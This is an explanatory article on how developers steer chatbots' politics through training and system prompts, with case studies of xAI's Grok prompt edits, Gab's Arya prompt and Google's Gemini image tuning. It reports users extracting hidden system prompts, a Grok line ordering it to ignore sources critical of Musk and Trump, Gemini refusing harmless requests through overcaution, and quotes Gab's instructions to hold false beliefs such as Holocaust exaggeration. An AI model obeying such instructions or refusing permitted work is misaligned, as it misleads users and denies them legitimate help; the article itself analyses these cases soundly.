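# Training a chatbot to be "anti-woke" or to seek truth: what explicit ideological instructions do to model behaviour

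## How does a developer give a chatbot a political disposition?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next. Its answers on taxes, abortion or immigration often favour one side, whether or not anyone intended that. Some developers have tried to control this by telling their chatbots, in written directions or through training, to be politically incorrect, conservative, anti-woke, neutral or truth-seeking. An ideological instruction is a direction of this kind, about the political or epistemic stance a chatbot should take. The best-documented case is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI (SpaceXAI by August 2026).

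It is unclear how broadly such an instruction changes a chatbot's answers. The chatbot might give conservative answers to a list of test questions but stop when the questions are reworded. Or it might express its new politics on every subject, including ones the developer never mentioned. The result depends largely on the stage of development at which the developer introduces the instruction.

A developer can give a chatbot a political disposition by changing the model's weights or the text it receives. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine how probable each next word is, given the words so far. Developers adjust them during training, through pretraining, fine-tuning and reward models. After training the weights stay fixed, and only the text differs between conversations. Developers can change that text through the system prompt and web search. The example used throughout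 is whether every parent should get three days of free childcare a week. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) put a statement to that effect to several models in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, as one of 239 taken from European websites that match voters with parties.

### Working on the weights

In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in trillions of tokens of web pages, books and papers, and adjusts its weights after each error. Without being given a position on childcare, for example, it learns to reproduce the mix of arguments about childcare in the text. Ceron and colleagues sampled the text behind three openly documented model families and used other language models to label each document. Political documents were rare. In the main collection for Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for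 AI, 3.8% of the sampled documents leaned left and 2.2% leaned right. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection. Across eight policy areas, the stance of the documents correlated closely with the stance of the models' answers, at 0.88 on average, but a correlation over eight points does not establish that different text would have produced different answers.

Intervening in pretraining is slow and expensive. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the whole training process for their larger model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at market rates. Pretraining took 47 of those days. Its share was even larger in *EngGPT2* (2026), at about 235,000 of 250,000 processor-hours, compared with 4,000 for everything after the base model was complete. The political text itself can be a small part of the data.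 In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), the passages that write a chosen character into the pretraining text made up only about 0.55% of the mixture. But a developer who wants to revise them has to pay for another long run.

A model that has only been pretrained, called a base model, continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. Given the childcare question, it may produce four more survey questions or an angry comment thread. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, trains it to answer. The chatbot will tend to endorse free childcare if the examples on social policy tend to end in an endorsement, and to set out only costs and benefits if the examples do that. Like pretraining, fine-tuning changes the weights, but it takes days or hours. All of Olmo 3's training after the base model took about nine days, including repeated trial runs.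 Changing only a model's politics can take very little text. Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, moved a version of GPT-3.5 to the right with 6.8 million tokens of conservative text, compared with the 5.5 trillion tokens used in the first phase of Olmo 3's pretraining.

Reward models come in because it is often easier to say which of two answers is better than to write the ideal one. People, or other models, compare pairs of answers. The reward model learns to predict their choices and gives any new answer a score, and further training pushes the chatbot toward answers that score well. Suppose the guidelines tell raters to mark down any answer that takes sides on childcare. The chatbot will learn to hedge, although nobody ever wrote it a hedged answer to copy. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the standard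 formula for what this training approximates:

new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(β × score) ÷ Z

Here β sets how strongly the scores change the probabilities, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a model supports free childcare 60% of the time and opposes it 40% of the time. If β is 1 and the reward model scores opposition one point higher, opposition rises to about 64%. The formula includes the old probability, so the earlier training still affects the model's answers.

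Pretraining also affects a reward model's scores, because a reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model. Christian and colleagues describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same comparisons, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. For a prompt requesting the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma version gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom". A developer who collects new comparisons, which takes raters' time and some days of computing, is therefore still building on an existing model's pretraining.

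Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the preference pairs. The result then depends a good deal on what the pairs rank. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracks a non-political trait, a preference for the harmless option, through the training stages of Olmo 3.1. The trait stayed flat through pretraining and fine-tuning, then jumped when training on preference pairs began. It remained near the base value after the same stage in a sister model, whose pairs ranked the quality of reasoning rather than the conduct of an assistant.

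### Working on the text

The system prompt is text that the developer places before every conversation, and the user usually does not see it. Adding one line that tells the model to answer as a fiscal conservative can be enough to make the childcare answer open with the cost to taxpayers. The model's weights do not change. The developer only has to write the line, which can take effect within minutes and adds a little computing to each conversation. Deleting it restores the old answer just as quickly.

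Web search gives the model more text to draw on, because the chatbot sends a query and reads the pages it gets back before answering. Its reply on childcare may then depend on whether the search found a ministry's fact sheet or a newspaper editorial against the scheme. Search adds a small cost to each question and doesn't change the model's weights. The developer can immediately switch it off or restrict its sources, but can't control what the web will contain next week, so the same model with the same prompt can give different answers on different days.

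### The default lean

A model's answers usually lean politically even when nobody has told it to take a side. Any ideological instruction starts from this default lean.

Rozado's 2024 study did much to establish that chatbots tend to lean left. Between December 2023 and January 2024, he gave eleven political orientation tests, ten times each, to 24 chatbots from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Most scored left of centre on most of the tests. On the Political Compass Test, which scores economic and social views from −10 (left or libertarian) to +10, they averaged −3.69 on economics and −4.19 on social questions. The Nolan Test placed most of them in the centre, and Rozado could not say why. Grok also leaned left, and the news site The Decoder noted in *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leans much further to the left* that this conflicted with Musk's campaign against a "woke mind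 virus".

Rozado also tested five base models, from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. They scored near the centre, but this does not establish that pretraining leaves a model neutral and later training adds the lean. Rozado rightly called this part of his results inconclusive. 42% of the base models' responses were invalid, against 11% for the chatbots, and many of the rest made little sense. When Rozado checked by hand how his software had matched the base models' replies to the test options, he agreed with it only 56% of the time. The base models' scores were also mostly indistinguishable from random ticking, which produces a score in the middle because left and right answers cancel. The base models may have had no lean, or they may have had one that they could not express in a questionnaire.

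Later work suggests that the gap between base models and finished ones is smaller than it first appeared, but still exists. Rozado's follow-up, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), examined what base models write when they are not filling in a test. Their policy recommendations, partisan vocabulary and tone about politicians all tilted mildly left. Ceron and colleagues also found that the Olmo 3 base model leans in the same direction as its finished versions, but more weakly. *Amazing, They All Lean Left* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning generally increases the liberal lean, but it relies partly on models' descriptions of themselves, which are poor evidence of how they work.

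In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, however, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven base models with their chatbot versions on disputes between countries and found little national preference in six of the base models. The base model of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China, while the chatbot favoured it at odds of about 18 to 1. Bladon and Bent concede that a base model may have a leaning their test did not reveal. National preference also differs from a left-right lean. The most likely explanation for the left-right lean is that pretraining produces a slight tilt and later training strengthens it. Researchers disagree about why later training would do this without anyone intending it. Rozado suggests that the cause is the instructions given to raters, or the practice of training new chatbots on ChatGPT's output. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political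 Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that training for harmlessness and honesty is enough to produce a left-wing lean.

### Three ways of measuring a lean

The oldest method is the forced-choice question, which requires the model to pick one option without hedging. It is easy to run and repeat, but the answers depend heavily on the forcing and the phrasing. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave ten models the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test without insisting on a choice, and four of the ten never made one. When they did insist, small changes in the wording of the request led GPT-3.5 to contradict itself on 23 propositions. It agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". Rozado replied that the answers may vary but keep leaning the same way. Debevc,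 Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, found support for both positions. Most of their eight models leaned left and libertarian on average over 300 variations of language, wording and format, but the size of the lean shifted with the format. They also warn against reading a score near zero as moderation, since their smallest model scored the same as a respondent who ignored the content would.

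A second approach lets the model write freely and classifies the result, usually with another language model as judge. This is closer to ordinary use and can detect slant that multiple-choice tests would miss. The judge in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) flags answers that leave out one side's arguments or hedge only one side's claims. But the judge may be biased too. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning, whereas the classifier that Ceron and colleagues built often labelled left-leaning articles as neutral. Researchers can limit the effect of this bias by adding a second judge from another company and checking a sample by hand, as *Poli-Bias* (2026) did.

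Researchers can also ask people to judge a chatbot's answers. In a study described by Stanford's business school, more than 10,000 Americans rated the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions, and on 18 of the questions they saw nearly all the models as leaning left. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 7,434 participants stated their own position on an issue and then said whether they approved of an answer. Ratings like these measure how readers react, which is what a company selling a chatbot cares about, but some readers object to hearing the other side at all. On abortion, an answer with one paragraph for each side got 26% less approval from conservatives than an answer that simply agreed with them. One participant dismissed a balanced answer on school vouchers because they thought there was only one side.

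### Surface change and stable change

If rewording a question can move a score, then a new score after an ideological instruction does not by itself show that the model has new politics. A surface change is a change in answers that disappears when someone removes the prompt, rewords the question, or changes the topic, the user or the setting. A stable change survives those same variations. Five checks tell them apart:

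- Remove the prompt. If the conservative answer on childcare goes with it, the weights never held it.
- Reword the question, or ask for an essay instead of a tick.
- Move to a new topic. A model that has turned right on immigration may answer on childcare exactly as before.
- Change the user. The six models in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) answered more like Democrats by default, but the lean collapsed, and in several cases reversed, once the prompt presented the person asking as a conservative. Presenting a progressive changed almost nothing. Part of the default lean may therefore be sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answers to what it takes the user to believe or want.
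- Change the interface. Software developers can reach a model directly through its API, often without the system prompt that the consumer app adds, so the same model can show different politics in the two places.

An instruction that exists only in a system prompt fails the first check. This matters little if the company never removes the prompt from its app, in which case the other four checks are more informative. Training automatically passes the first check but can still fail the others, for instance if it changes the model's answers only on the subjects in its training examples. Either way, the model's answers have to be compared with those it gave to the same questions before the instruction or training, because its default lean also shifts with the wording and the user.

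## What have developers told their chatbots to be?

The effect of an ideological instruction depends on its wording and on the stage at which the developer introduces it. Publicly known instructions fall into four kinds. Some give the chatbot a partisan identity, such as "you are a conservative". Some permit it to make claims that other chatbots avoid. Some set an epistemic rule for how it should form its views, such as seeking the truth or distrusting the media. Others demand diversity or balance. All of these instructions are too short to cover every question people ask, so the model has to infer what they imply for most topics, including free childcare.

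### A partisan identity

A model told only "you are a conservative" has to infer policy positions from what it has learned about how conservatives write. Conservatives disagree on childcare, for example, with some objecting to the cost and others wanting the state to do more for families. A developer can narrow the range of positions by listing beliefs, as Gab, a right-wing social media platform, did for its chatbot Arya.

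In April 2024 a forum user called mozz posted a system prompt that Gab's chatbot Arya had given out. Chatbots can invent such prompts, but other forum users got the same wording, including one who had expected a hoax. Gab had told Arya to believe that the 2020 US election was rigged, that climate change is a "scam" and that the Holocaust was exaggerated, all of which are false. Gab also told it to oppose vaccines, treat race as a biological reality, and accept the "great replacement", a conspiracy theory in which elites deliberately replace white populations with immigrants. The prompt lists about ten beliefs, mostly about race, sex, medicine and history, and none about taxes or public spending. An answer on childcare would therefore have to come from what the model has learned about people who hold the listed beliefs.

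The same prompt contained instructions of the other three kinds. Gab described Arya as "unbiased, and impartial", asked it for "a balanced and truthful perspective on all topics", and told it not to fear politically incorrect opinions. Gab also asked for several viewpoints on every subject, but banned words such as "however" and "but". These demands conflict when a user asks about climate change, because the model can hardly set out several viewpoints, call climate change a scam and avoid every qualifier within the one or two paragraphs that Gab allowed. The prompt did not rank these demands, so the outcome depends on which ones the model's earlier training makes it follow most readily.

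Less is known about how Gab built the underlying model. The company says Arya was "built with Christian values and conservative principles", as quoted in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Notes to the Parallel Polis Podcast, by Gab's chief executive Andrew Torba, describe a plan to build an open-source AI with help from Gab's users. Torba reasoned that a model's output reflects the biases of whoever supplies its data, which suggests he was interested in training as well as prompting. But FCAS, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, found no public information about how Gab had trained or fine-tuned its AI.

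Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* credits fine-tuning for the conservative answers that Gab's chatbot Arya gave to two political quizzes. But a system prompt listing beliefs could also produce those answers, and Gab is known to have used one. Telling the two explanations apart would require giving the model the same quizzes without its system prompt.

Gab uses the identity as a selling point. In an email to users quoted by FCAS, Torba promoted Arya as the only model to test consistently in the "right-wing quadrant of the political compass". Later tests only partly support this claim. Other sellers of openly conservative chatbots have also promised truth. Charisma News reported on a chatbot marketed under Ronald Reagan's nickname, the Gipper. Its promoter called for "a truthful AI chatbot" that conservatives could use without fear of being "canceled or shamed".

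### Permissions and epistemic rules

xAI has mostly avoided telling Grok which side to take. In July 2025 it told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports. The full line added a condition, that the claims be "well substantiated". Taken literally, this requires no change at all, since a model could have the permission and never use it. The model has to work out which claims count as politically incorrect and how much evidence is enough. It also has to settle whether the developer is merely allowing such claims or asking for more of them. The second reading is a natural one, because people seldom bother to permit something they don't want.

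Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change a chatbot's responses, and that turning up political incorrectness brings "a flood of politically incorrect posts". Mahadevan was explaining antisemitic posts that Grok had already made, and other factors might have contributed to them.

In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reports that xAI's own account of that failure included a related line, which told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The line describes a temperament rather than just giving permission, so a model that takes on the persona has to infer what else such a person would say. The line was missing from the prompts that xAI had published, so the public record of Grok's instructions is incomplete.

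Grok's prompts include rules about whom to believe. One prompt from the first half of 2025 called Grok "extremely sceptical" and told it not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". A later one told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) linked this change to complaints from users. Dave Lee, in a Bloomberg column that TechCentral republished in June 2025, pointed out that the earlier wording doesn't specify which outlets are "mainstream" or what Grok should rely on instead. Grok can search posts on X, Musk's social network, in near real time, so those posts are an obvious substitute.

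An instruction to seek the truth is even vaguer. Almost every developer would endorse the goal, but the instruction gives no method for reaching it. For the childcare question, it might lead the model to look up what three free days a week would cost, but it can't settle whether the state should pay, because that depends partly on what people think governments are for.

A developer can also impose an unwritten epistemic rule by choosing the chatbot's sources. Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, runs on the AI search engine Perplexity. Brookings found that the chatbot drew on the same handful of conservative outlets for every question, even when their articles had little to do with the subject. Brookings saw little sign that anyone had adjusted the chatbot in other ways.

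### What Musk has said he wants

Musk complained about chatbots' politics before xAI existed. In December 2022, a Twitter user asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to turn off GPT's "woke settings". Musk joined in, equating "woke" training with teaching an AI to lie and calling the danger "deadly", as Fortune (2023) recounts.

In April 2023 Musk announced an alternative. He told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that it would be a "maximum truth-seeking AI" that would try to understand the universe, according to the Associated Press story in Fortune, *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called 'TruthGPT'* (2023). Inquirer Technology's *Elon Musk says he will start 'TruthGPT' AI* (2023) reports that Musk thought this "might be the best path to safety" because an AI that wants to understand humanity is less likely to destroy it.

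That argument is about curiosity and has no political content. A curious AI might support free childcare or oppose it. The argument becomes political with Musk's other premise, that chatbots like ChatGPT lie when they are politically correct. If that were right, a model that pursued the truth would end up anti-woke without further instruction.

When Musk introduced Grok in November 2023, he also described its personality, calling it "based" and fond of sarcasm. "Based" is internet slang for holding unfashionable opinions without apology, and people on the right often use it as praise. Musk has continued to promise that Grok will be both truth-seeking and based, though the two can conflict because an honest inquiry sometimes confirms the fashionable opinion.

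The conflict soon appeared in practice, as Grok's early answers leaned left. When the psychologist Jordan Peterson complained about them, Musk blamed the training data, saying that the internet was "overrun with woke nonsense", according to TechCentral. This reply is compatible with the original premise but makes it hard to test, because a left-leaning answer now counts as evidence of contaminated data, whatever reasoning it contains.

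Musk later applied the same reasoning to Grok's sources. Musk Watch reports that after Grok used information from Media Matters, a progressive watchdog group that Musk was suing, Musk told it "your sourcing is terrible" and promised an update that week. In June 2025 Musk asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", for use in Grok's training. Czopek found many falsehoods among the replies, including claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Covid vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. It is not known whether xAI used any of the replies. If it used them without checking, it would have trained Grok to treat political incorrectness as a sign that a claim is true.

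The two promises came together again around the start of March 2026, when xAI was releasing a test version of Grok 4.20. Musk called it "BASED" and "the only AI that doesn't equivocate when asked if America is on stolen land". A company spokesperson told Fox News that it was "the only non-woke AI in existence, engineered to pursue maximum truth". The evidence on offer, which Miller (2026), in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, describes, consisted of screenshots:

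| Question | Grok | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is America on stolen land? | No | Yes | Yes, in the end | Complex |
| Is Trump racist? | No | Declined to say yes or no | Declined to say yes or no | Not a simple yes or no |
| Was Trump right to order the strike on Iran? | Yes | No | Too nuanced to say | Too nuanced to say |

Musk and other enthusiasts picked these examples. Two of the three questions demanded a yes or no, and small changes of wording can reverse an answer in that format. The questions are also odd tests of truthfulness. Whether land counts as stolen depends on what someone means by "stolen" and which laws they think applied at the time. A flat "no" is more decisive than "it's complex", but not obviously more accurate. Musk's post counted ChatGPT among the "weak sauce", even though its "yes" was just as flat.

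### The guidance for xAI's tutors

Musk's public statements don't reveal how xAI trains Grok, and the company's documents contain little about it. Stanford CRFM is a research centre that scores AI developers on disclosure. Its *xAI Transparency Report* found that xAI's privacy policy mentioned the role of users' data in training but didn't directly address the centre's question.

The best evidence comes from a February 2025 Business Insider investigation into the instructions xAI gave its "AI tutors", the workers who review and label Grok's answers. xAI told tutors to watch for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", according to Snoswell's *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*. It also told them to challenge answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics, according to a summary of the same reporting in Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind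 Grok*. One worker told Business Insider that the general idea seemed to be "training the Maga version of ChatGPT".

Two other rules in the documents sound more neutral. Grok should not "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias", and it should not claim that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not. The rule against false balance is sensible, because an answer about whether the Holocaust happened should not treat denial as a reasonable view. But tutors have to decide which debates have only one respectable side, and xAI had asked them to look for left-wing bias in particular. A tutor might therefore mark down an answer that supports free childcare to promote equality between men and women, and pass one that opposes it because of the cost.

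In this sort of training, the tutors decide what counts as "woke ideology", whereas a model told to "avoid woke ideology" in a system prompt has to interpret the phrase itself. The trained model need not be shown the phrase, because it learns whatever pattern the tutors' judgements have in common, including any prejudices they share.

The guidance is therefore evidence that xAI tried to change Grok's politics through its weights, but it does not show how far the attempt succeeded. xAI may have used the tutors' judgements heavily or hardly at all. Even strict guidance might not have changed much, because training on ratings starts from the probabilities the model already has. The worker's remark is one person's impression of the project's purpose, and the passages Snoswell quotes from the documents do not contain the word "conservative".

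### Diversity and balance

The best-known instruction with a left-wing slant came from Google. In early February 2024, the company enabled its Gemini chatbot app to create images of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users were soon sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complaining that Gemini seemed to refuse to draw white people. Brookings also lists inaccurate images of US Founding Fathers and nineteenth-century senators, and TechCentral mentions female popes.

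Google stopped the Gemini app from generating images of people within three weeks. Raghavan (2024), the senior vice president responsible, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. Someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity, he wrote, but a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should have produced what the user asked for.

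Raghavan identified two faults. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and the model had become far more cautious than Google intended, so it refused some harmless requests. The first fault illustrates how a demand for diversity leaves out the exceptions. Requests for a dog walker and for a German soldier in 1943 both leave race unstated, but a human illustrator would infer the soldier's race from the date. The model had to recognise such exceptions itself, and often it did not.

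Google presented the tuning as a way to serve its users, and Raghavan mentioned no political aim when he explained it. But many on the right, including Musk, took the images as proof that Silicon Valley was imposing its politics on AI. A developer who tells a model how to represent race is taking a position on a contested question, even if the developer thinks of it as good product design.

It is less clear at what stage Google intervened. "Tuned" could mean fine-tuning or hidden text that the app added to each request. Among outside accounts, Brookings suggests that Google may have overcorrected for racial bias during training, while Lee's column refers to a prompt.

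Lee also argues that Google can improve Gemini with better and more diverse data, whereas xAI can keep Grok "non-woke" only by limiting what it knows. The claim about Grok has some merit where Grok's critics object to well-established facts, such as the reality of climate change. The claim about Gemini doesn't fit Google's account. Raghavan blamed a rule that lacked exceptions, and a model trained on more varied pictures of chief executives could still apply that rule to Vikings.

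The change in Gemini affected subjects that Google had never intended it to reach, such as medieval warriors and the papacy. But Raghavan described the app as a product separate from Google's search engine and its underlying models, so the same behaviour need not have appeared elsewhere.

Developers usually tell their chatbots to be balanced or objective in written answers. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that defines how ChatGPT should behave, tells it to "assume an objective point of view", a phrase a spokesperson pointed out to Miller. The model still has to choose which positions to include and how much space to give each. An answer that gives one paragraph to supporters of free childcare and one to opponents looks balanced, but it leaves out people who would offer free childcare only to poor families.

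## What happened when xAI rewrote Grok's instructions in 2025?

xAI rewrote Grok's system prompt repeatedly in 2025, including at least four times in ten days in July. Each edit was a rough experiment on what a few lines of text can do to a chatbot's politics, because xAI could change the text overnight while Grok 3 remained its main model from February until 9 July. The results are hard to read, however. Before mid-May users could see the prompt only by getting Grok to repeat it, and the copies that xAI published afterwards were incomplete.

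### Two edits that xAI disowned

In February, days after Grok 3 came out, X users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and then asked to see its reasoning. Czopek reports that they found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed it was real. In *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, Nolan (2025) reports that Babuschkin said a former OpenAI employee who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" had changed the prompt without asking anyone. Babuschkin added that Musk had played no part and that xAI had removed the line as soon as users pointed it out.

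The line restricted Grok's sources and gave it no opinion to express. Its effect seems to have been brief, since Grok replied that Musk "amplifies disinformation" in a test Nolan published a day after Babuschkin's posts. By April, however, Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that xAI may have fine-tuned the model or adjusted its output in some other way. Different search results could also explain the change. Babuschkin answered "Good point" when someone called for more openness about controls other than the prompt.

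At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that answers questions on X. Users who asked about a baseball player, a photo of a dog or enterprise software got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim that Musk has promoted. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company did not say who made the change. A supposed copy of the prompt circulated, but it came from Grok itself. Kröger and Barkett (2025) could not include the prompt in their experiments for *Don't Change My View* because xAI never published it.

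A day later Grok said it was "skeptical" that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews. The Decoder thought this might be a side effect of the instruction about South Africa, because the supposed prompt also told Grok to doubt "mainstream narratives" in general. But general scepticism can't be the whole explanation. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* describes the first prompt that xAI published, which still called Grok "extremely skeptical", yet by 21 May Grok was answering questions on both subjects from mainstream academic sources.

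xAI promised three remedies. It would publish its prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Publication mattered most to outsiders, who could now compare one version with the next.

### The July edits

In June Grok told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and more deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) notes that this has been true since at least 2001. But Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised changes. On 4 July he announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly", and new lines appeared in Grok's public prompt that weekend.

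Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, reproduce several of the edits that followed, and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes another:

| Date | What xAI did | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July | Told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and gave it permission to make well-substantiated "politically incorrect" claims | NPR |
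| 8 July | Removed the permission | NPR |
| 11 July | Told Grok to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media" | The Decoder |
| 12 July | Added "Your response can be politically incorrect as long as it is well substantiated" | Neumann and colleagues |
| 15 July | Removed lines about dry humour and vulgarity; told Grok to rely on "independent analysis" and not on the "stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI" | Neumann and colleagues |

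The dates are approximate. Neumann and colleagues say xAI removed the permission on 9 July, a day later than NPR reported, probably because of time zones. For the same reason, the entries for 11 and 12 July may describe a single edit.

The permission was thus missing for only a few days, and Grok 4 launched on 9 July with the same permission in its own prompt. BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reports that xAI deleted the permission on 15 July, but MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found it in the published files afterwards. Both are probably right, because xAI kept separate prompts for separate products. Neumann and colleagues quote the prompt for "Ask Grok", the function that answers users on X. Kröger and Barkett print the prompt for Grok 4, which contains the permission next to a line that, according to Willison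 (2025), xAI added on 15 July. Grok may therefore have had the permission in one product but not in another.

xAI explained some of these edits. It did not answer NPR's questions about the lines of 6 July. After Grok's antisemitic posts on 8 July, the company blamed an update that it had made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports. xAI said the update had let outdated instructions back into the prompt. The lines it singled out did not include the published permission, which may be why it felt able to restore it so soon. For the edits of 15 July, its explanation was that Grok 4 had been looking up Musk's and xAI's views when users asked for its own.

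xAI did not expect the new wording to be enough. In a comment in the prompt file two days earlier, it had written that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). This matters for anyone who wants to use the July edits as an experiment, because it means that xAI was planning to change the weights at about the same time as the text.

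Another difficulty is that the published files have gaps, though these may not be deliberate. Willison points out that xAI updated the public copy by hand, so a live prompt could differ from the published one through carelessness.

### The New York Times test

In September 2025 the New York Times published an attempt to measure the edits' effects. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. They used Grok's API and placed one of xAI's old system prompts before each question, which The Decoder describes as effectively recreating the chatbot's earlier behaviour. They repeated the questions to collect thousands of answers, and compared prompts including those of 16 May, 6 July and 11 July.

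By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. But its answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage FlowingData quotes. heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that the answers swung clearly to the left in the first update after the antisemitic posts, then back within days. The gap between Grok's economic and social answers grew over the period.

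The summaries in The Decoder, heise and FlowingData report which way the answers moved, but not how far they moved or how each was classed as left or right. A small change of emphasis may therefore count as much as a reversal. Direction alone is also weak evidence of an overall tilt. For example, if 35 questions were each equally likely to move either way, a split of at least 21 to 14 in favour of the right would occur about one time in six. Repeating the questions helps to rule out chance in the individual answers. The division by topic is stronger evidence than the total, because random variation would be unlikely to move economic answers one way and social answers the other.

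That division does not fit well with the idea that xAI simply made Grok conservative. Grok may have applied the instruction to distrust established authorities in a libertarian way, which would favour less government in the economy and fewer restrictions on abortion. This explanation fits the answers on discrimination less well, and nobody has tested it. Not every social answer moved left, either. On 8 July Grok said there were "potentially infinite" genders, but by 11 July it was calling that idea "subjective fluff" and insisting there were two.

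Grok's answer to the question about political violence changed with its prompt. With the prompt of 16 May, it declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, because it lacked "neutral statistics". With the prompt of 6 July, it answered that data and analysis associated the left with more violent incidents. That answer contradicts NPR's account of the evidence, even though the new prompt asked for well-substantiated claims.

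The test can show that the prompt caused these changes only if the rest of the system stayed the same. That condition holds if the reporters ran every prompt on one model. If they instead switched from Grok 3 to Grok 4 when xAI did, both the prompt and the model changed between 6 and 11 July. Different Grok models can respond very differently to the same conversation. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 through the API with the same scripted conversations about abortion. When the script presented the user as strongly liberal, the average stance score was 9.24 for Grok 3 and 4.41 for Grok 4.3, though these averages rest on only 34 and 44 answers respectively.

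Better evidence for the prompt's influence comes from "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. The Times gave it the same 41 questions and got much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This suggests that, at least on these questions, Grok's rightward slant came largely from the prompt rather than from the underlying model.

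Even a perfectly controlled version of the test would measure only how xAI's published instructions affect a model, not everything that shaped the replies users saw on X. There, Grok also reads the thread it is replying to and can search for recent posts. The political violence question suggests that this matters. Grok answered it directly on X in June, when the May prompt was apparently still in force, but the same prompt produced a refusal in the Times's test. The users may have phrased the question differently, or Grok may have found statistics through a search.

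### Misinformation or low fertility?

The Times's article describes how one of Grok's answers changed overnight. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it replied "misinformation and disinformation". Musk disliked this and promised to "fix that by morning". WUSF (2025) reports that Grok's new answer was "low fertility rates", a favourite concern of Musk's.

The timing makes it likely that xAI intervened, but it doesn't show how. None of the July lines quoted above mentions birth rates. The instructions to distrust the media might have made Grok less likely to name misinformation, since news organisations often warn about it, but they would not explain why Grok named fertility rather than, say, immigration or public debt. Grok might have found Musk's opinion by searching X, where he had just complained about the earlier answer. xAI might also have added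 an unpublished line to the instructions, or changed the model.

The question can also make a small change look large, because it allows only one answer. If Grok named misinformation 45% of the time and low fertility 40% of the time, a shift of a few percentage points from one to the other would reverse its most common answer, even though its answers overall would barely change. With only one reply from each day, the replies could also differ by chance, without any edit to the instructions.

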